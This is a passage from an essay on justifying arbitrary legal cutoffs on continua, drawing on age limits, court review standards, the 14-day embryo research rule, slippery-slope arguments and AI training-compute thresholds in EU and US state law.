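On that view, a critic who proves that 5.2 would have been slightly better than 5 has shown that the legislature made a small mistake, worth 4 in the example. But if a minister had picked 5.2 because a friend's system scored 5.1, the decision would be corrupt. Endicott agrees that a corrupt decision really is arbitrary, since private gain is no reason for a public choice.

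### Reasons to pick one number and keep it

A lawmaker can have good reasons to choose some number without having a reason to prefer any particular one. Vermeule (2015), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, calls such a choice rationally arbitrary. He is writing about government agencies that cannot attach probabilities to the outcomes of their options, and he thinks flipping a coin would be rational in some of these cases. Courts should then defer to the agency, though they can check that it first made a proper effort to find out more. The drafters of the AI bill are in a similar position once they have narrowed the range as far as research reasonably allows.

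One reason to settle on a single number is that it helps people coordinate. In the standard example, whether people drive on the left or the right matters much less than that they all drive on the same side. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two of them could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places and times would have worked as well, but these were focal points, options that stand out so that each person expects the others to choose them.

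Twenty-four hours is a focal point for running time, and so is a whole number on a ten-point scale. Such numbers are easier to defend against lobbying. If the bill set the threshold at 5.3, a lobbyist could ask why not 5.4, and the drafters could only answer that they had to stop somewhere. They can defend 5 more easily because there is no obvious place to stop once the line moves away from it. A line in another country's law can also be a focal point, and copying it spares companies from building to two specifications, as long as the foreign law attaches similar consequences to it.

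Coordination explains less here than it does for driving. Once everyone else drives on the left, each driver wants to as well, but an operator may prefer to avoid the duty whatever other operators do. Coordination gives her a reason to want regulators, auditors, insurers and her own engineers to use the same number, but no reason to want to be above it.

Equal treatment is another reason for a fixed number. In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, Gowder holds that officials should act under existing public rules that draw no irrelevant distinctions between people. Such rules put citizens on a more equal footing with officials and on an equal footing with one another. A published cutoff of 5 does this even if its exact position is arbitrary. If a regulator picked a new number between 4.5 and 5.5 for each operator, every number would be within the reasonable range, but operators with identical systems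 would face different duties and would depend on the regulator's goodwill.

How the number is chosen also matters. People are often happier to let a coin decide between two equally good claims than to let a person decide, which is odd if both methods are equally arbitrary. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, suggests that this is because everyone can see that a coin is unbiased, while a person who says she is choosing arbitrarily may be biased without knowing it. Round numbers have some of the same advantage. So does choosing a number before anyone knows which companies will fall on each side of it, although that may be impossible in an industry with few large companies.

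### Conventions about noisy parties

In the same paper, Dougherty asks whether people can settle a vague moral question among themselves, without a legislature. A noisy party is clearly acceptable at eight in the evening and clearly unacceptable at three in the morning, but no single millisecond in between makes the difference. Half past eleven is a borderline case. Dougherty thinks such cases are uncomfortable because the host cannot say whether she should feel guilty and the neighbours cannot say whether they are entitled to resent her. He compares the feeling to that of a driver who has felt a bump in the road and wonders whether he has run over a neighbour's pet.

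Suppose one resident happens to end her party at midnight, the next host copies her, and it becomes the custom. If the neighbours merely put up with it, nothing has changed morally. But if they all accept midnight as the proper time, and everyone knows that they do, then on Dougherty's view midnight becomes the moral limit. By accepting the custom, the neighbours give up their claims against noise before midnight and take on an obligation to stop by then. They could have done the same by voting at a residents' meeting. The convention has moral force because people have the power to waive claims and bind themselves, and it would have had as much force if they had settled on a quarter to twelve.

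Dougherty argues that an unjust custom does not bind the people it oppresses, even if they have learned to accept it. A custom also does not bind a minority who reject it, since the majority cannot waive other people's claims, unless the minority accept that such questions should go to a majority vote. In another of Dougherty's examples, a community cannot make it clearly permissible to end the life of a foetus whose moral status is in doubt merely by agreeing that it is, because the reasons against doing so do not come from the community's own claims and so are not its to waive. The community could still agree to be stricter with itself than morality clearly requires.

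Some philosophers would give the community more power than this. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft 2023) discusses Henry Richardson's view that the moral community can determine what is right by its own further efforts when valid moral norms leave open what to do.

Dougherty's more modest account already covers a good deal of lawmaking, because many people who dislike a particular statute accept that a legislature should settle the matter, rather like residents who accept a majority vote. But it does not cover people who have not agreed to any cutoff, such as the victims when an AI agent run from one country empties bank accounts in another. Since those victims have not waived their claims, the legislature can only argue to them that the range was well supported. If it was not, the convention among its own citizens is no defence.

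### The operator at 5.05

The operator of a system that scores 5.05 can accept all these arguments and still feel wronged. She must pay 10 to comply, while her neighbour, whose system scores 4.95, pays nothing. The duty prevents harm worth 10.1 in her case and would prevent harm worth 9.9 in his, so a difference of 0.2 in harm prevented leads to a difference of 10 in what they pay. The drafters also admit that raising the cutoff to 5.1 would have exempted her with almost no net loss to the public.

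People usually reply that somebody would be just over the line wherever it was. This is true, and it defeats her demand that the drafters move the cutoff, since moving it would only pass the complaint on to the operator at 5.15. But it does not show that she has no complaint, because she is still worse off than a nearly identical neighbour.

A better reply is that the duty prevents slightly more harm than it costs her, so her burden is not pointless. She objects mostly to her neighbour's exemption, and the legislature exempted him because, below 5, the duty costs more than the harm it prevents. She also knew the threshold in advance, it applied to everyone, and nobody chose it with her in mind.

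I would not expect her to be fully satisfied, and she need not be. Dougherty points out that telling someone "we chose by a fair procedure" does not give a reason for the choice itself. The legislature can give her reasons for having a line, for the range and for the procedure, but it has no further reason for the exact number. Her remaining complaint is roughly proportional to the size of the jump at the line. A charge of 10 may be acceptable for the sake of a workable rule, but the same reply would sound callous if crossing the line meant ten years in prison. Lawmakers can reduce the complaint by introducing the duty in stages or making it cheaper to comply.

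A different operator has a stronger complaint. His system's true score is 3, but the regulator's test gives it 5.2. He pays 10 to prevent harm worth 6. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 5.1 would not help him, because his system's measured score would still be over it. The problem is the measurement, so he needs a better test or a way to prove that his case is different.

### When a line is illegitimate

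Massachusetts law forced Robert Murgia, a lieutenant colonel in the state police with twenty-four years' service, to retire at 50. He had passed a physical examination about four months earlier, according to PastPaperHero's study guide *Massachusetts Bd. of Ret. v. Murgia*. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976). The justices held that the law needed only a rational basis, and that it had one because physical ability tends to decline with age.

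Karst (1986), in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia*, calls this the most permissive form of review, because the rule survived on the ground that it was not "wholly unrelated" to keeping the police fit. Under that test, a court checks little more than whether the line is wholly arbitrary. Karst also objects strongly to the Court's view that older people have not suffered from stereotypes about their abilities. If they have, judges have a reason to examine age-based rules more closely.

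Murgia's complaint was that he was fit and the state had a test that showed it, not that the retirement age should have been 51 instead of 50. Before 1976 he might have relied on a doctrine that barred some laws from treating one fact as conclusive proof of another when a person could show that the second was not true of him. The law review note *The Burger Court's "Newest" Equal Protection* interprets the decision as the end of that doctrine. In *Vance v. Bradley* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same lenient standard to a rule that made American diplomats retire at 60, although civil servants working abroad beside them did not have to.

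The test became even more lenient in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Congress had required cable television systems to get a local franchise, except those that served commonly owned buildings without using public land such as streets. A company therefore needed a franchise if it put a satellite dish on one building and ran wires to separately owned neighbouring buildings. A lower court could not think of a reason for the distinction, so it asked the Federal Communications Commission, the agency in charge, which offered none of its own.

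The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the distinction anyway. It held that an economic classification survives if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it, whether or not Congress had those facts in mind. The Court suggested, for example, that a single landlord might bargain with the cable company on behalf of all the tenants. It also suggested that where buildings had separate owners, the first company to install a dish could undercut any rival because it could reach the next building for the price of a few feet of cable. The Court added that judges should be especially restrained when a legislature has to draw a line.

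Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but wrote that this test was "tantamount to no review at all". He was surely right that a clever lawyer can think of some reason for almost any line. The test can still be defended as a rule about who decides, because judges who demanded good evidence for every number in the tax code would end up writing the code themselves. But a line that passes the test may still be a bad one, so drafters who want to justify a cutoff should be able to give the actual reasons for it.

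European courts generally ask for more. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must pursue a legitimate aim and be suited to achieving it. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work as well, and its burdens must not be excessive compared with its benefits.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union show how this works for age limits. In *Wolf* (2010), the Court accepted a maximum age of 30 for joining the fire service in Frankfurt. It had evidence that few firefighters could do the most demanding work past their mid-forties, so the service needed recruits with enough years ahead of them. In *Vital Pérez* (2014), it rejected the same limit for the local police in Oviedo, Spain. The work was less demanding, and candidates already had to pass strict physical tests, which could screen out the unfit without excluding everyone over 30.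 Murgia would have had a much better chance under this approach, since he had passed such a test.

A milder alternative shows that a duty is unnecessary only if it works as well. Judges who took necessity too literally would bring back the sorites argument, because a critic could say that a duty starting at 5.1 would burden fewer people than one starting at 5 and do almost as much good, and then say the same of 5.2. But moving the cutoff from 5 to 5.1 would let through harm worth 101 that the duty would have prevented, so the alternative does not work as well. At the final stage of the test, courts weigh those extra harms against the 100 that ten operators would save, and they usually leave legislatures some room, which the European Court of Human Rights calls the margin of appreciation.

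The American and European approaches differ most when a proxy is crude and a better test is available. Justice Thurgood Marshall, the only dissenter in *Murgia*, wanted American courts to review laws more strictly when more important interests were at stake. That seems right, and the Court has in effect done so where a prisoner's life is at risk. It allowed Massachusetts to treat an officer's fiftieth birthday as conclusive, but later refused to let Florida treat an IQ score of 70 the same way. The two rulings do not conflict in law, because they arose under different parts of the Constitution, and they fit the idea that people with more to lose should have more chance to show that the number is wrong about them.

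None of these tests requires a reason for the exact number. They can catch a line based on an irrelevant quantity, a line far outside the range that the evidence supports, or a harsh rule where a milder one would work as well. Lenient review may miss a number chosen to favour or punish a particular company, because a judge who accepts any conceivable reason need not ask for the actual reason.

A line on a continuum is justified, including its arbitrary last digit, if it meets these conditions:

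- The law needs a line for this duty, because a sliding scale or a case-by-case standard would work worse.
- The quantity tracks the harm that the duty is meant to prevent, and its measurement error is small compared with the range of scores.
- Evidence about costs and harms supports a range, and the lawmakers have stated their assumptions and how much weight they gave to each kind of harm.
- The number lies inside that range.
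- A body with authority over the people affected chose the number, openly and without aiming it at anyone. If no better reason was available, it chose a round number or one already in use.
- The number was public before it applied, and it applies to everyone in the same way.
- The jump in burdens at the line is no bigger than the purpose requires, and is one that lawmakers could defend to the person just above it.
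- People whom the measurement badly misdescribes have some way to show it, and the more they stand to lose, the better that way is.
- Someone has the job of checking whether the range has moved.

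## Making exceptions and revising the line: age limits and embryo research

After a legislature sets a number, it still has to decide how to treat people the number doesn't fit and when to change it. Lawmakers have the most experience doing both with age limits. Age is a convenient proxy because officials can check it on a document, nobody can fake it by not trying, as they could on a test, and people know years ahead when they will reach a given age. But people of the same age differ widely in maturity, which is what most age limits are meant to track.

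### Why one person comes of age several times

An English child can face criminal charges from the age of 10 but cannot legally consent to sex until 16. An American can vote at 18 but cannot buy alcohol until 21. People who object to one age limit often cite another. Before the US lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, supporters of the change argued that a man old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote.

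That argument assumes every age limit measures the same thing. But knowing that burning down a school is wrong takes less maturity than judging whether to sleep with someone older, and stopping after three drinks among friends takes a different kind of maturity from either. The harm from a mistake also varies, since an immature drinker may kill somebody on the way home, while an immature voter adds one vote to millions.

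To find out whether these abilities mature at different ages, Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, in a study published in 2019. On average, reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, but self-control took longer, a difference they call a "maturity gap". *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, a review that covers such studies, puts full maturity in impulse control, planning ahead and resisting peer pressure in the 20s. Icenogle and colleagues conclude that the law can reasonably set one age for decisions people make calmly and a later one for decisions they make when excited or with others.

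The study compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the gap between 15-year-olds and 25-year-olds could reflect when they were born rather than their age. The results are also averages. They give lawmakers an order for their age limits and a rough range for each, but no exact ages.

Lawmakers don't always follow that order. Most American states let people drive at 16 and vote at 18, even though voting involves calmer decisions than driving with friends in the car. A legislature can reasonably give some weight to teenagers' need to get to work in places without buses.

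### Testing the person instead of the date

Some laws let people below the age line show that they are mature enough. Britain's health department once advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraceptives to girls under 16 without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, challenged the advice, and in 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her by three to two. Under the test now called Gillick competence, a child under 16 can consent to a treatment if she fully understands what it involves. A 13-year-old might therefore be able to agree to a filling but not to heart surgery. Once patients turn 16, their consent is valid without any test.

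Some American states have a similar "mature minor" doctrine. Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted a version in 1987 that uses rebuttable presumptions, which here are conclusions the court draws from a child's age unless someone disproves them. Children under 7 cannot consent to treatment. The court presumes that a child between 7 and 14 lacks the capacity to consent and that a child of 14 or older has it, but either side can bring evidence to the contrary. Turning 14 therefore changes only who has the burden of proof. This is a much smaller change than an ordinary cutoff makes, and it matters only when the evidence is close.

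Individual tests suit medicine because a doctor has to explain the treatment anyway, but a shop assistant with a queue of customers can't assess each one's self-control before selling them whisky.

The assessor's own opinion can also influence the result. When a teenager agrees with her doctor, nobody checks whether she understands the treatment, but if she refuses, she may seem not to understand it. In the early 1990s English judges held that a court could override even a competent minor's refusal. One case involved a 16-year-old with anorexia. Protecting her life was a good reason to override her refusal, but it had little to do with how well she understood the treatment.

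Appearance can mislead assessors too. In a 2014 experiment by Phillip Goff and colleagues, American college students judged black boys described as felony suspects to be, on average, about four and a half years older than they were. An assessor who makes the same mistake will expect too much of the boy being assessed.

A standard test might reduce such bias, but it would have its own errors. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* describes an attempt to build such a test from measures of self-control, risk-taking and response to emotion. The researchers tested 141 children three times between the ages of 11 and 18, and their index estimated a child's age to within about ten months. An error of that size would leave doubt about anyone who scored within ten months of a cutoff at 16. The researchers also found that boys in advanced puberty were less mature on these measures than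 other boys of their age, so an adult who judges maturity by looks may take the less mature boy for the more mature one.

### Exceptions for couples of similar age

A legislature can also soften a cutoff by adding a second number. In 2008 Canada raised its general age of consent from 14 to 16, but 14- and 15-year-olds can still legally consent if their partner is less than five years older, and 12- and 13-year-olds if their partner is less than two years older. The law mainly exists to stop older people exploiting younger ones, and the gap between two ages is a better proxy for exploitation than either age alone. Nobody has to assess anyone's maturity, and couples can work out whether the exception applies to them.

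But the exception creates new cutoffs. A relationship between a 15-year-old and someone four years and 364 days older can be legal, while a partner born two days earlier would be committing a crime. The exception also covers a manipulative partner who is only four years older.

Those who write an exception also choose who benefits from it. Kansas reduced the penalties for sex between teenagers close in age, but only if they were of opposite sexes. Matthew Limon, who had just turned 18, received a sentence of more than 17 years for a consensual act with a boy who was nearly 15. He would have faced about 15 months if the other teenager had been a girl. The state's highest court struck down the opposite-sex requirement in 2005. The law's age limits were reasonable enough, so a critic who examined only those limits would have missed the flaw.

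### Deaths around the twenty-first birthday

Even a well-drafted age limit may be in the wrong place, and evidence about what happens at the line can be hard to interpret. In 2009, Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin published the best-known study of the American drinking age. They compared people just under and just over 21, much as Hansen later compared drivers on either side of a cutoff for drunk-driving penalties. Just after turning 21, people drank on 21% more days, and their death rate rose by about 9%, mainly from car crashes, suicides and alcohol itself. Carpenter and Dobkin allowed separately for the birthday and the day after it, so deaths from birthday celebrations don't explain the increase.

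The method fails if something else also changes at 21. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* found a sharp change in alcohol use at 21 among fatally injured drivers, but it raises the possibility that people are leaving college or starting full-time work at about that age. Such transitions could explain a gradual change but are unlikely to explain a jump at the 21st birthday.

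Carpenter and Dobkin's result shows that the limit prevents deaths among people just below it, but not that 21 is the right age. If the limit were 22, the same method would probably find a jump in deaths at 22, and a legislature that took every jump as proof that its limit was too low would keep raising it. To choose an age, lawmakers also have to decide how much it matters that a limit stops adults from drinking when most of them would do so safely. They would need to know whether new drinkers die because they are young or because they are inexperienced, since a higher limit might prevent deaths caused by youth but would only postpone deaths caused by inexperience.

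Comparing different limits is more useful for this choice, and changes in the American drinking age allow such a comparison. In the early 1970s more than half the states lowered their drinking age, many of them to 18. Researchers then found more crashes among young drivers in those states, and in 1984 Congress pressed every state to return to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money.

### Life sentences from 18 to 21

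Christopher Simmons was 17 when he murdered a woman in Missouri, and the trial court sentenced him to death. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. In 1989 it had allowed states to execute people for murders committed at 16 or 17. The majority reasoned that young people are more reckless than adults, give in more easily to pressure and have less settled characters. It conceded that these traits do not disappear at 18 and that some 17-year-olds are more mature than some adults. It chose 18 because society already used that age for many purposes.

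Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in dissent, would have let juries consider each defendant's maturity. Simmons's case supported her view, because he had planned the killing and told friends that they could get away with it as minors. The majority feared that a brutal crime would make jurors overlook a defendant's youth or even hold it against him, as the prosecutor had encouraged Simmons's jury to do.

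In 2012 the Court also barred mandatory life sentences without parole for crimes committed before 18. State courts then extended that protection to young adults under their own constitutions. In 2021 Washington's highest court ended mandatory life without parole for people who were 18 to 20 at the time of the crime. Massachusetts went further in 2024 and barred life without parole altogether for anyone under 21, as *Michigan's High Court Is Charting a Course Against Punitive Excess* (2025) reports. Michigan ended mandatory life without parole for 18-year-olds in 2022 and for 19- and 20-year-olds in 2025. Its court found no meaningful difference between these ages in brain development or blameworthiness, according to the State Bar of Michigan (2025), and the second ruling could lead to new sentences for nearly 600 people.

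Some of this is sorites reasoning. If 19-year-olds deserve protection because they hardly differ from 18-year-olds, then 21-year-olds deserve it because they hardly differ from 20-year-olds. Nichanian (2025), in *Another State Restricts Life Sentences for Young Adults*, notes that one of the Michigan judges, Richard Bernstein, would have extended the ruling up to age 25. The same reasoning could also lower the line year by year until 12-year-olds are treated as adults.

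One way to tell sorites reasoning from evidence is to ask whether the argument would work equally well if the line were moved. The claim that nothing changes on the eighteenth birthday is sorites reasoning, because it applies equally to the twenty-first. Findings about self-control suggest that the difference between young people and adults is large at 15, smaller at 20 and eventually gone, so an argument based on them stops working at some age.

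The evidence still doesn't single out 21. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* cites scans of 103 people aged 5 to 32 in which the brain kept maturing into adulthood. It also puts the peak of mental ability in the thirties, but nobody proposes starting adult sentencing that late. Ferguson (2025) reports in *Mich. Justices Bar Mandatory Life Terms For 19-, 20-Year-Olds* that the two Michigan dissenters objected to reshaping the law on a "parade of neuroscientific studies". They had a point, since a scan can show that a brain is still changing but not how much blame the person deserves. The *Roper* majority had already conceded the basic finding in 2005, though courts had since gained better evidence about people aged 18 to 20.

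A stronger argument for the higher line is that wrongly excluding someone does more harm than wrongly including him. In Washington and Michigan the rulings only make life without parole optional, so if they cover a mature 20-year-old, the state must hold a hearing, but a judge can still impose that sentence. Failing to cover an immature one may keep him in prison until he dies for something he would not have done at 30. The penalty has also become harsher. The Michigan court noted that, until 1969, most people in the state with this sentence left prison in less than 24 years. A line that was tolerable then may not be tolerable now, even without new findings about the brain.

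### Fourteen days in a dish

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists be allowed to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for no more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains that growth must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. After it forms, at about day 14 or 15, an embryo can no longer split into twins, so the committee treated the streak's appearance as the beginning of an individual. At that stage the embryo also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain.

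These reasons supported a range of days more than a single day, so the 14-day limit was arbitrary only within that range. Britain's obstetricians had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and other groups wanted an earlier limit. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* reports that Warnock admitted the choice was in one sense arbitrary, but she wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce, and said "everyone can count up to 14". She also denied that the committee had drawn the number "out of a hat".

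For about 25 years the limit barely restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics now reports that researchers destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not because of any technical obstacle. The Progress Educational Trust, which campaigns for a longer limit, argues that the limit also discourages work on earlier stages by putting researchers off projects that come near day 14.

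The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, used to prohibit growing embryos past 14 days. According to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, it dropped the ban in 2021 without proposing a new limit and called for public engagement before countries changed their laws. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended a limit of 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

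Supporters of a 28-day limit often begin with the fact that embryos can now be grown for longer. This argument fails the check used on the birthday argument, because once laboratories can reach day 28, the same fact will support day 42. The expected benefits are a better reason. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* lists fewer early miscarriages and earlier detection or prevention of heart defects and spina bifida. This reason supports day 42 less strongly, because after about four weeks researchers can study tissue from terminated pregnancies instead. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, also closes at about that time, providing a visible marker for the limit.

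But the proposal would abandon some of Warnock's reasons. An embryo of 28 days is past the point of twinning, and its nervous system has begun to form. People who think an embryo's moral status grows gradually, an approach the UK Government endorsed in 2005, can accept research at that stage in return for large medical benefits, but they should admit that they are changing the justification for the limit as well as its length.

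Ministers have shown little interest in changing either. In 2016 and again in July 2025, the government said it had no plans to extend the limit (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). On 4 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government would not reform the 1990 Act in the current session because it lacked parliamentary time (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The regulator may not be pressing for a change either. In its briefing for that day's debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA asked for powers over patient safety, online services and fines, and did not mention the 14-day limit. The Nuffield Council planned to publish a full review in autumn 2026. As of December 2026 the limit is still 14 days.

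### How one change leads to another

Opponents of a 28-day limit can accept that day 28 differs from day 42 and still worry that Parliament will end up there. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, explains why this may be reasonable. He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision someone likes makes it materially more likely that other people will later take one she opposes. What matters is whether enough voters, legislators and judges will hold the line between the two, even if a philosopher could. He describes several ways they may fail to, and most of them could apply to embryos:

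- The first step can make the second cheaper. Laboratories that have paid for equipment to reach day 28 would need to spend less to reach day 35.
- It can change attitudes, because people tend to assume that whatever is legal is acceptable.
- Each step can be too small to seem worth a fight, especially to voters who don't want to look like extremists.
- It can change who has power. New research creates jobs and companies, and the people in them will lobby for more of it.
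- It can create momentum, by making the winning side look unbeatable.

Another mechanism depends on a wish for equal treatment. Volokh imagines a vote on whether the state should pay for pupils to attend private schools. A direct proposal to pay for all private schools, including religious ones, fails because 50% of voters would support it. But 60% support paying for secular private schools only. Once that passes, 60% vote to add religious schools, because some people who wanted no payments at all think excluding religious schools is even worse than paying for every school. The first step passed with the votes of the 20% who wanted to pay for secular schools only, and they end up with the result they like least.

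Michigan's two rulings could fit this pattern. A judge who doubted that 18-year-olds needed protection might still think it unfair to deny it to 19-year-olds once 18-year-olds had it. We can't tell from the record whether that happened, since judges who were simply persuaded by the evidence would have voted the same way. Volokh adds that lenient review of legislation, such as the American test that Stevens called no review at all, reduces this risk, because courts that let a legislature treat similar cases differently will not force it to extend the first step.

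LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, is more sceptical. He thinks slippery-slope arguments are especially likely to be vague, that they sway people too easily, and that another argument can usually make the same point better. The history of these limits partly supports him. Britain's 14-day limit has lasted more than 35 years, and American states lowered their drinking ages and then raised them again, so anyone who predicts a slide should at least explain what would cause it.

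### Fences

The writer Scott Alexander describes a slope on which each step changes the person who decides about the next. He imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi accepts, because he could do a lot of good with the money and would remain a pacifist in practice. But he is then slightly less opposed to violence when he considers a second pill, and after enough pills he is a murderer. The sorites argument about heaps differs because removing a grain does not change anyone's standards.

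Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a conspicuous stopping place that people commit in advance to defend. Gandhi might decide on five pills and give his most valued possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The number five is arbitrary, but once he has committed to it, he must choose between stopping there and having no reliable limit, whereas simply comparing five pills with six would always favour six. The fence relies on the focal points that help to justify round numbers, and adds a penalty for crossing.

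The fourteen-day limit on embryo research has worked as a fence of this kind. But if legislators refuse to reconsider any limit for fear of what might follow, they will keep bad limits along with good ones, including some whose reasons stopped applying long ago.

### Revising a line without inviting erosion

A legislature can leave a limit open to revision and still make it hard to weaken. It should first publish its reasons along with the number. Warnock's committee did so, so anyone can see which of its reasons would also support a 28-day limit. The reasons should also be narrow. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Rizzo and Whitman, points out that a step in law or policy usually needs a justification, which later reformers can reuse for steps its original supporters never wanted. For example, "Research on weeks three and four could prevent miscarriages" is harder to reuse for further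 extensions than "science has moved on".

The law should also fix dates for review. Britain's embryo law was last amended in 2008, and its regulator has been asking for changes since 2023, but reform has to compete with other business for parliamentary time. A fixed date would at least make somebody look at the evidence. Reviews shouldn't come too often, though, because each one gives lobbyists another chance. If every review carries a 10% risk that pressure alone will loosen the limit, the risk of this happening at least once in ten years is 65% with annual reviews and 19% with reviews every five years. But longer intervals also leave a bad limit in place for longer, so the interval should depend on how fast the facts are changing.

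Before a review begins, the legislature should state what would count as evidence for a change. It could accept proof that the harm is larger or smaller than people had thought, that obeying the limit has become more burdensome, that the penalty has changed, or that a better measurement exists. It should reject any argument that would apply equally well to the new limit. It should apply the same standard to proposals to tighten the limit and to loosen it, as the history of the drinking age suggests. If the evidence supports a change, one move to a limit with its own justification is safer than several small moves, because each small move makes the next look minor.

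People who would gain from the result should not gather the evidence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* is a reasonable model. It sets out separate stages for the science, the ethics and a public dialogue before comparing the policy options. Parliament would still make the decision.

Revising a legal limit sometimes means changing what it measures, not just the number. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, but these don't come from fertilisation, so there is no obvious day from which to count to 14. A review limited to choosing between 14 and 28 days would not address this problem. The Nuffield Council recommends separate rules for these models, and warns that treating them legally as embryos has in effect halted such research in Australia.

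Embryo research took about 26 years to come close to its limit. The AI bill's drafters, like legislators who have to update compute thresholds, can't expect to have nearly that long. They will need to review the line more often, and therefore need a stricter rule about what evidence justifies moving it.

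## Compute thresholds in AI law

Since 2023, several laws have identified the most powerful AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in European Union law and ten times higher, 10²⁶, in California, New York and Illinois.

### Counting the operations

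A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text, which they split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

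training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU line, while training one with 120 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over it. Training compute crosses the line at about 111 billion parameters, where nothing special happens to the model, so the line is locally arbitrary in the same way as the fairground's 120 centimetres.

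The estimate works well in practice. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

An outsider can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip achieves 40% of its maximum 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can therefore compare the developer's figure with the developer's records of chips and time.

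People can still disagree about what counts toward the total. California counts the original training and any later fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also count the compute used to generate artificial training text. They accept estimates accurate to within 30%, but the two models in the example differ by only 20%, so an honest developer could put either one on the wrong side of the threshold. This hardly matters for most models, because those on the market differ in training compute by factors of ten or more.

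### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ line, requiring developers to report any model above it to the government and share safety test results. The order set a much lower line, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, much as American states set a lower alcohol limit for young drivers. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had reached 10²⁶ at the time, so the duty applied only to future models.

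President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state lawmakers had already started using its 10²⁶ threshold. California's legislature included it in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, used 10²⁶ again. By then the number had become a focal point, and lawmakers who wanted a different one would have had to explain why.

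The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023. The Commission said this would cover the most advanced models of the day, which were OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. American officials had set their threshold just above the leading models rather than just below them, and neither side derived its number from a measurement of harm.

The Center for Data Innovation concludes that these definitions have no strong technical basis. That is true of the exact numbers, but there was a reason to start with thresholds near the top of the range of training compute. Developers had found that more compute usually produced more capable models, and nobody knew what the next generation could do. This gave little basis for choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

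### How the laws use the lines

| Law | Line | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | A rebuttable presumption, with power to amend the number |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| New York, RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | California's definition |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | California's definition, plus independent audits |

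In the EU, a developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", but the developer can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Unless it succeeds, the developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that incident reports are valuable because regulators might otherwise never learn about dangers they hadn't thought to ask about.

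A developer can argue that its model should be exempt despite being above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable or influential as those above it. As algorithms and hardware improve, the Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

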